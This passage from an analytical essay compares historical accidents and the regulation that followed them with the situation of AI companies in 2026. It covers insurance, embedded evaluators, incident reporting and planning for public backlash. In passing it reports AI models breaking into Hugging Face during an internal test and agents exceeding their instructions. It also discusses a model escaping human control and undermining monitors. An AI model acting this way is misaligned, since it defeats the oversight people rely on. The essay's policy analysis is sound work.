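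The official inquiry established fatigue as the cause of only one of the three Comet crashes, the one at Elba, and thought it a possible cause of the one at Naples. The official cause of the Calcutta crash is still the storm. Even so, all three are often attributed to fatigue. The Science Museum's *Section of upper fuselage of Comet G-ALYP showing fatigue cracks*, for example, calls the Elba aircraft the second Comet lost to fatigue.

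The inquiry held public hearings, and the government published the inquiry's findings in February 1955. The Ministry of Transport and Civil Aviation's *Report of the Court of Inquiry into the Accidents to Comet G-ALYP* (1955) states that de Havilland had given "every assistance" and had followed what engineers then considered good practice. The Air Registration Board, which set the technical standards for British aircraft, had also believed that a cabin able to withstand double its normal pressure would be safe from fatigue. The Board's chairman was Lord Brabazon, who as Moore-Brabazon had helped investigate the R101 crash.

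The minister accepted all the inquiry's recommendations. Hansard (1955) records that BOAC had 17 newer Comets on order and was considering raising that to 20. From 1956, British rules required makers to run fatigue tests on a cabin they had not already used for strength tests.

The redesigned Comet 4 opened a jet service between London and New York on 4 October 1958, according to BAE Systems' *de Havilland DH.106 Comet 3 and 4*. Pan American first carried paying passengers on the Boeing 707 three weeks later, on 26 October, from New York to Paris. But Boeing and another American company, Douglas, won most of the orders. De Havilland built only 114 Comets of all types (Key.Aero's *de Havilland DH106 Comet*). Boeing delivered 725 commercial 707s by 1978 and built another 154 of a shorter version, the 720.

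The substitute explanation fits this case well. The Geography of Transport Systems' *Boeing 707* lists a speed of 350 mph for propeller airliners and 590 mph for the new jets. Airlines had good reason to want jets, but they did not have to buy them from de Havilland. The prior trend also predicts the success of jet travel, because several manufacturers were already developing jets, but it does not predict that the leading company would fall behind.

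The three crashes killed 99 people, almost as many as the elixir, but they did not stop jet travel. De Havilland's openness probably helped it keep BOAC as a customer, but the company had still lost four years. The whole industry, including de Havilland's competitors, also learned about fatigue in pressurised cabins from the inquiry's findings. Boeing might have taken the lead even without the crashes, since the 707 was much larger than the Comet and at least one American airline wanted a Comet with more seats.

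### Organised advocates

Birkland's research suggests that the outcome also depends on whether people were already campaigning for safety measures before the disaster, a factor the table leaves out. An earthquake and a hurricane can do equal damage but lead to different policies. Scientists and engineers study earthquakes in advance and press for safer buildings, so an earthquake strengthens an existing campaign. For hurricanes, Birkland found "no discernible advocacy coalition". Meteorologists studied the storms, but nobody pressed in the same way for measures to limit the damage, and politicians mostly paid for relief and rebuilding.

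Mowl summarises Birkland's explanation of why a sudden event helps people who want change. More attention usually brings more criticism of the current policy, and the people responsible for that policy have little time to prepare a defence. Campaign groups also find it easier to recruit members and organise protests. These advantages are much greater if the groups exist before the disaster.

This fits the drug laws, whose supporters had spent years on their bills. Three Mile Island is harder to explain. The NRC rewrote many of its rules after the accident, but it already had that power, so the change did not depend on campaigners winning a vote in Congress. According to Mowl, Birkland found that the accident gave a strong anti-nuclear movement a rallying cry but had no real effect on policy, a conclusion that is too sweeping given the NRC's new rules.

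### Disasters that changed little

*Policy Shock* (2017), a book edited by Edward Balleisen and three colleagues at Duke University, examines how governments responded to oil spills, nuclear accidents and financial crises. It uses ten historical case studies from the United States, Europe and Japan to compare the kinds of rules that followed each crisis and how governments investigated the causes.

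Some governments responded by reorganising their agencies or tightening their standards, while others made cosmetic changes that hid how little they had done. The editors conclude that governments should have permanent bodies of experts to investigate crises, as the NTSB does for transport accidents in the United States.

The book can't show how often disasters lead to new rules, because it mostly covers crises after which some rules did change. Balleisen, Bennear and colleagues (2017) explain in its final chapter, *Recalibrating risk*, that they chose these cases to learn how such change happens. They also name several crises that perhaps brought no significant change, including American mass shootings and Hurricanes Katrina and Sandy. Some major rules arrive without a crisis, such as the American programme against acid rain in 1990.

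*Trajectories of Crisis-Driven Regulatory Change* (Balleisen 2014), an earlier presentation on the project, lists conditions that make significant change more likely. One is that the government had already worked on a reform that opponents had blocked, which fits both drug laws. The list also includes severe harm with clear victims and villains, a sense that the same thing could happen to "us", and several similar crises in succession.

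Severe harm was not enough to bring major change after the Deepwater Horizon disaster of 2010, when an oil rig blowout killed 11 workers and released nearly five million barrels of oil, many times what the Exxon Valdez had spilled. Balleisen listed the disaster, with a question mark, as a case of limited or cosmetic change. He made that judgment four years afterward, which may have been too soon, since he also notes that new rules often take a decade or more.

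### Too many explanations for eleven accidents

The table compares eleven accidents on six possible causes. Even if each cause had only two values, there would be 64 possible combinations, and the accidents can cover at most eleven of them. The table can therefore seldom show what happens when one cause changes and the others stay the same. The accidents also differ in ways the table leaves out, such as country, decade and the company's wealth.

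An explanation can seem to work by luck. A worthless explanation with a 50% chance of fitting each accident would still fit at least eight of the eleven about 11% of the time. With four such explanations, the chance that at least one would do this well is about 38%, if their results were independent. The real risk may be higher, because anyone who fills in the table already knows how each case ended and can easily read a vague entry in a way that suits the result.

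A few cases can still disprove a strict rule. Three Mile Island shows that an accident doesn't have to be deadly to change an industry, and the Comet shows that an honest company can lose its lead. Evidence about particular decisions can also support a causal explanation in one case, without showing that it applies to others. For example, DuPont told its customers why it was leaving the implant market, and Pan American ordered its flying boats before the Hindenburg burned.

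Birkland studied whole classes of disaster, which reduces the selection problem that comes with using only famous cases. But half of those classes are natural disasters, which governments cannot ban or replace with a safer product, as they might a technology.

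## What accidents imply for AI companies and their regulators

An AI company decides how much to spend on safety, but other companies share the losses when it has an accident, as makers of other implants did after Vitek's jaw implants failed. A company that considers only its own losses will therefore reject some safeguards that would be worth the money to the industry as a whole.

### A worked example

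Suppose a safeguard costs an AI company $50 million a year and cuts the yearly chance of a disaster from 4% to 2%. A disaster would cost the company $1 billion and its rivals $9 billion, because the rivals would lose some customers and new laws would apply to them too.

On average, the safeguard would save the company 2% of $1 billion, or $20 million a year. That is less than the price, so the company doesn't buy it. But it would save the industry 2% of $10 billion, or $200 million, which is four times the price.

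Suppose the companies set up a mutual insurer, which they own together. It charges each company 30% of the loss that company is expected to cause its rivals. The safeguard cuts a company's premium from $108 million a year (30% of 4% of $9 billion) to $54 million. The company now saves $54 million in premiums and $20 million in losses of its own, or $74 million in total, so it buys the safeguard. Any charge above about 17% of the expected loss to rivals would have been enough.

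The safeguard might also delay the company's next model. If the delay loses the company $100 million of business to rivals, the safeguard costs it $150 million in total, and it again declines. For the company to adopt the safeguard, the insurer would have to charge it about 72% of the shared loss. Yet the industry would still be better off with the safeguard, because the rivals gain the $100 million that the company loses.

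A rule that binds every company solves this problem, since no company gains business from a delay that affects them all. With five companies of equal size, each pays $50 million and saves $200 million on average, because each also benefits from the others' safeguards.

| | Average yearly saving | Yearly cost | Does the company buy? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company alone | $20 million | $50 million | No |
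| With the mutual insurer | $74 million | $50 million | Yes |
| With the insurer and a delay | $74 million | $150 million | No |
| With a rule for all five companies | $200 million | $50 million | Yes |

A company can therefore sincerely ask for a rule that it would not follow alone, as OpenAI may have done when it asked Congress for mandatory standards. The rule works less well if foreign companies can ignore it, because customers can switch to them.

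Nobody knows the chance of a disaster this precisely. If the safeguard cut that chance from 0.4% to 0.2%, even the industry would save only $20 million. The safeguard might still be worth buying, because the example leaves out harm to the public.

It is also uncertain how much a company's accident will hurt its competitors, and some may gain from it. Waymo probably gained from Cruise's accident, and a company that expects to gain from a competitor's accident has no reason to pay for that competitor's safety. The Hugging Face break-in looks more like Three Mile Island in this respect, because the bills that followed it would bind all the leading developers.

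### Liability and insurance

Trout (2024), in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, proposes to regulate AI disasters much as American law treats nuclear ones. The proposal covers "critical AI occurrences", meaning events that cause catastrophic losses or easily could have. The developer's liability for them would be:

- strict, so victims would not have to prove that the developer was careless
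- exclusive, so victims could sue only the developer
- limited, so the developer would owe nothing above a fixed cap

Exclusive liability would spare AI's suppliers the kind of lawsuits that drove DuPont out of the implant market. But it would also protect a supplier or customer whose carelessness helped cause the disaster.

Bankruptcy already limits what developers can pay, so the cap favors them less than it seems to. A company worth $50 billion loses no more in a trillion-dollar disaster than in a $50 billion one. Trout would therefore set the cap well above what a developer could pay by itself and require the developer to buy insurance for the difference. Trout doubts that a cap much higher than about $200 billion would make companies more careful.

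Compulsory insurance also addresses what economists call the winner's curse. The company that most underestimates the danger is likely to build fastest, and so may well lead the market. If it has to buy insurance, it pays a yearly premium based on the insurer's estimate of the danger rather than its own.

Trout expects insurers to prevent disasters as well as pay for them. There have been too few AI disasters to estimate the risk statistically, so insurers would have to study how one could happen and inspect the companies they cover. They would probably also have to pool their money, because no single insurer could carry the risk. A pool would have no competitor to copy its safety research or attract its customers with laxer terms. American nuclear insurers already have one such pool, which covers harm to the public and sends its own engineers to inspect plants.

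This could work for AI only if inspectors knew what to look for. Ajeya Cotra, who works at the testing nonprofit METR, doubts that anyone does yet. She writes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that there are no settled methods for measuring whether a powerful model might try to escape human control. An insurer could charge for that uncertainty, but it would struggle to decide which company deserved a discount, and in the worked example the company bought the safeguard because of the discount. Trout's proposal would also make a company pay only for harm to outsiders, which excludes the business that rivals lose, and that lost business makes up much of the $9 billion in the example.

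Tran (2026), in *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law*, reports that large insurers are trying out policies for losses from chatbot errors, where it is fairly easy to identify the victim and measure the damage. For catastrophes such as nuclear accidents, governments often have to act as the insurer of last resort. Tran asks why taxpayers should do the same for AI companies, whose products may not benefit everyone as vaccines do.

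Responsibility is also harder to assign when the companies behind a product are in different countries. Tran imagines a company in South-East Asia that builds a medical chatbot on a free American model. If the chatbot gives dangerous advice, local courts can probably deal with the local company, but it is unclear whether the American developer owes the patient anything.

### Whether AI has anything like INPO

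The nuclear industry set up its own inspection body, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), nine months after Three Mile Island. Less than five months after the Hugging Face break-in, the AI industry has no equivalent body, but two companies have let outside evaluators work in their offices.

Evaluators used to test mainly finished models, shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, because the problem arose much earlier in development. AI companies also controlled what evaluators published. When METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it needed approval from OpenAI's communications and legal staff to publish its report.

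Dario Amodei promised in September to give evaluators much more access to Anthropic. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a METR team had started work. A Ukrainian news report, *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026), describes the terms. Six METR researchers have company laptops, desks and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk teams. Anthropic cannot veto what they publish, but it can remove a few categories of information, such as customer data and details of how its models are built. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a removal was justified.

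METR had already been studying how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, under broader limits on publication. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR staff, equivalent to about two and a half full-time people, spent eleven weeks at Anthropic and held about fifteen interviews. They took no payment except free use of Anthropic's models. They estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times.

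METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) opens by warning that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic could remove anything that was not already public, and it said it wanted to avoid helping other AI developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions, and it listed the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers therefore know roughly what is missing, but they have to trust METR's judgment of it.

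OpenAI began a similar but narrower scheme a month after Anthropic. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names four groups: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. They publish their own findings, but OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask them to delay publication. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says six of its staff will spend four months at OpenAI. They will examine whether models try to undermine the controls on themselves or their successors, and whether a monitor could detect such attempts in the models' reasoning. Apollo can tell the public about the limits on its work. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of the tests OpenAI uses to catch deception and cheating.

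Sam Altman promised outside researchers "employee level" access, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) finds OpenAI's pilot much more restrictive. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) agrees that the pilot falls short of the promise, but praises the choice of evaluators and notes that OpenAI let them in voluntarily.

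Anthropic compares METR's staff to the government examiners who work inside large banks. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, rejects the comparison because METR has too few people and Anthropic can take away any authority it has. METR also admits that some of its staff have close friends at AI companies and that it shares a building with some of those companies' employees. Gyges thinks the rules for accountants would bar many of METR's staff from such work.

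METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* supports part of this criticism. In it, METR concedes that it needs good relations with the companies and that this affected how it designed the study. For example, METR let companies drop out without any public announcement, an option that a bank examiner does not have to offer.

The table compares both schemes with INPO.

| | INPO | METR at Anthropic | OpenAI's assessors |
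|---|---|---|---|
| Companies covered | Every American reactor owner | One | One |
| Inspectors | About 20, for two weeks at each plant | Six, with continuing access | Four groups, for limited periods |
| Standard they apply | The industry's best practice | None agreed | None agreed |
| Reports | Confidential | Public, with some information removed | Public, with removals and possible delays |
| Pressure to improve | Other chief executives, insurance premiums and a regulator | Publicity | Publicity |

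The AI evaluators see more of a company's daily work than INPO's teams do, and they publish their findings. But they have much less power over a company that ignores them, and even INPO needed the regulator's help at Peach Bottom.

AI evaluators also have no agreed standard to apply. Cotra thinks it is too early to talk about "verifying" safety, because the companies' claims are too vague to prove or disprove, and that evaluators should instead gather evidence and publish as much as possible. Competitors could then copy methods that work, outside scientists could join the debate, and the public could tell a strict evaluator from a lenient one. INPO could keep its reports secret because its inspectors already knew how a good plant should run. If Cotra is right, AI companies need open reports more than nuclear plants did, and the material that Anthropic removed in November was a serious loss.

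Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has made the proposal closest to INPO. Axios' *AI godfathers converge on regulations* (2026) compares it to FINRA, the industry-funded body that polices American stockbrokers under federal supervision. Reviews before release would be voluntary at first and could later become a condition of selling a model. The proposal would fill two of the gaps in the table, because it could cover every company and a regulator would back it.

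### Reporting accidents and near misses

An industry can learn from near misses only if it hears about them, and the nuclear industry did not hear about them before Three Mile Island. The Progressive (2026) criticizes California for giving AI companies fifteen days to report a catastrophe, and argues that no government body can then do anything about it.

*AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (Ortega, 2025) proposes a stricter system, modelled on those for nuclear power, aviation and dangerous biological research. Before releasing a frontier model, a company would have to write a structured argument that the model does not threaten national security. The company might claim, for example, that the model cannot help a programmer with no security training find and exploit flaws in real software. Any event that weakened such a claim would count as an incident,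 even if it did no harm.

The company would have to tell a government agency within 24 hours of discovering the incident. The agency could coordinate an emergency response and examine the model to find the cause. It could then make every relevant company fix the same weakness, and this power is probably the most valuable part of the proposal. In July, OpenAI's competitors had no duty to check whether they had made OpenAI's mistakes.

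But Ortega's system covers only models already released to the public, so it would have missed the break-in, which happened during an internal test. Ortega says companies could in principle write the same kind of argument for models they use internally. They would also need to make precise claims, because hardly any evidence can count against a vague one.

*The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (Barkett, Graham and colleagues, 2026) recommends supplementing independent investigations with a system like American aviation's, in which people can report problems anonymously and without blame. Such a system would bring out everyday problems that staff would otherwise keep to themselves. Cruise shows why this matters, since its employees had good reason to fear what officials would do with the truth. Anonymity would be harder to protect in AI, however, because only a handful of companies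 build frontier models and each would recognise its own incidents.

The two systems can coexist. The law could require companies to report a model's escape within a day, and still let an engineer report a disabled alarm without risking anyone's job.

### Planning for the day after

Some AI companies are preparing for a public backlash, a different kind of disaster from the ones they test for. *AI companies plot "day after" scenarios for public revolt* (Curi, 2026) reports that executives at Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies have been privately working through what voters and politicians might do after a catastrophe. The executives think the most likely catastrophe is a cyberattack that cuts off banking, the internet, or even power and water. Many people in the industry told Curi they expected a major event within six to twelve months.

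Much of the preparation is educating members of Congress. According to Curi, executives saw no chance of a law at the time, but wanted to influence the proposals that politicians would turn to after the first disaster. They expected Democrats to try to shut AI down quickly. OpenAI said its exercises cover a range of scenarios, none of which it treats as inevitable. Anthropic declined to comment.

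AI companies are writing their proposals before a policy window opens, as the drafters of the 1938 drug law did. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) examines OpenAI's plan for a federal law, which the company published on 2 June, six weeks before its models broke into Hugging Face. Altman met congressional leaders that same week. Axios reports that Altman wants an American-led international body to certify countries and companies, while Amodei wants a federal agency that could, from its first day, block a release.

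Campaigners are preparing as well. The Progressive calls for a bill "on the shelf" that would let the government shut down a dangerous system immediately, without weeks of debate. An article from the office of Rep. Lieu, a co-sponsor of the AI Kill Switch Act, calls this year's incidents "warning shots" and argues for mandatory standards. Nolan (2026) reports in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that employees asked Washington in July to help design a plan for slowing AI down. Such a plan would be useful in a crisis even to politicians who see no need for a slowdown now.

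A law that companies helped to write may serve them better than the public. Axios notes that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic already have the lawyers and security teams that strict rules would require, whereas a small competitor would have to hire them. Common Dreams describes a letter in which AI companies urged governments to pay for defences against AI cyberattacks and to give hospitals and water utilities access to defensive AI. JB Branch of Public Citizen, a consumer group, warned that this would further enrich Silicon Valley.

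Self-interest and good advice are hard to separate here. Hospitals probably do need better defences, and AI companies know more than Congress about what their models can do. The agency Amodei proposes could block Anthropic's own releases, and a company seeking only its own advantage would be unlikely to suggest that. But the agency could also keep newcomers out.

If Congress acts quickly, it may also pass whatever bill is ready, even if the accident was about something else. Suppose a criminal shuts down a power grid using a free model downloaded months earlier. A bill requiring large companies to get approval for new releases would be ready to pass, but it would do nothing about the model the criminal used. Such mismatched rules can last for decades, as the requirement to prove that drugs are effective has since thalidomide.

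Waiting for calm would avoid that, but then nothing may pass. Axios' *3 ways leaders could avert an AI doomsday scenario* (2026) notes that politics moves much more slowly than AI, and that Washington has not agreed on how far to go. The 1938 drug law suggests that it is better to add a clause about the actual failure to a bill that Congress has already debated.

### Would a limited accident help?

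Many people who worry about AI expect a warning shot to make governments and companies take safety seriously. The nuclear industry's inspectors and the safer CT scanners are both evidence for this view. Others fear one accident could destroy public trust and deprive the world of a useful technology. Curi expects the first serious harm from AI to turn an already wary public further against it.

Some accidents have led to bans and others have not, depending partly on whether anyone had a remedy. Scanner makers had one, for example, while implant makers did not. For AI, some remedies already exist, such as monitoring internal tests. But there is no remedy for the deeper problem of reliably giving a model the goals its developers intend, so an accident caused by that problem would be much more likely to lead to bans.

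People can also learn the wrong lesson from a near miss. Barkett and colleagues describe how engineers on the American space shuttle found that hot gas had damaged the rubber seals of its booster rockets on several flights. Each safe return made the damage look more acceptable. In January 1986 the engineers argued against a launch in freezing weather, but managers overruled them. The shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after lift-off, killing all seven people aboard.

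Barkett and colleagues see the same habit in AI companies, which treat each release without a disaster as evidence that the next will be safe. They chose three famous disasters as examples, so their paper cannot show how often the habit leads to disaster. But OpenAI's staff did let tests continue after warnings in May and June. Since late August, according to Сизов, a new case of AI agents exceeding their instructions has become public every week or two. People may become more alarmed with each case or get used to them.

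### Can anyone still stop AI?

Curi gives two reasons why AI may be too widespread to halt. The economy now depends heavily on building data centres, so a sudden stop could cause a recession. And anyone can download capable open-weight models and run them on their own computers, where no company can switch them off. A hacker recently used Chinese models to steal the data of tens of thousands of South Korean bank customers, and then asked Anthropic's Claude Code where to sell it. Anthropic could have closed the hacker's account, but nobody could have switched off the downloaded models.

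These arguments show that governments cannot remove the AI that already exists. They are weaker evidence that governments cannot stop companies from building more powerful models, because that takes huge data centres, which are hard to hide. Neither the forced withdrawal of Anthropic's models in June nor the slower training that Cotra reports at OpenAI and Anthropic caused a recession. American utilities did something roughly similar when they stopped ordering reactors but kept running the ones they had.

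A longer halt would be much harder. It would hurt the companies that build data centres and the investors who lend to them. It would also need other countries to take part, since Chinese developers could otherwise overtake American ones. Governments can probably enforce a short pause at a few companies, but nobody has shown that they could enforce one worldwide for years.

Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026) describes a related dispute among AI companies over whether it is safer to release powerful models widely or to restrict them. If dangerous models are already widely available, hospitals and banks need strong models to defend themselves. But each new open-weight release gives attackers a stronger tool that nobody can recall. The answer may depend on the model, because restricting one that is much more capable than the free models gives defenders time to prepare, but achieves little if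 it is no better than they are.

### An accident too large to learn from

Industries have usually become safer by studying their failures. Engineers were able to find the Comet's weak window corners because most Comets were still intact, and the manufacturer and its customers survived to use the finding. Some people fear that the first serious AI accident will not leave people able to learn from it in this way. If an AI system permanently escaped human control, people could not fix the problem afterwards, even if an inquiry found the cause.

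Most of the remedies above would also fail in such an accident. No insurer could pay for it, and a company that expects to go bankrupt anyway has little reason to care how much worse the damage gets. Trout accepts that some AI risks are uninsurable and leaves them to the government. Reports within 24 hours would help only if the harm took longer than that to become irreversible.

The main reply is that small failures come before large ones and give people time to react. There have been many small failures in 2026, and companies have tightened their safeguards after them. Even if the next accident is much worse, companies will be better prepared for it than they were in June.

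That reply assumes the models will change slowly enough for the lessons to stay relevant. Cotra thinks nobody can be confident of this even a few months ahead, because AI systems that improve their own successors might suddenly become far more capable. A large failure might also look nothing like the small ones. In July an alarm led OpenAI to its models, but a more capable model might not set one off.
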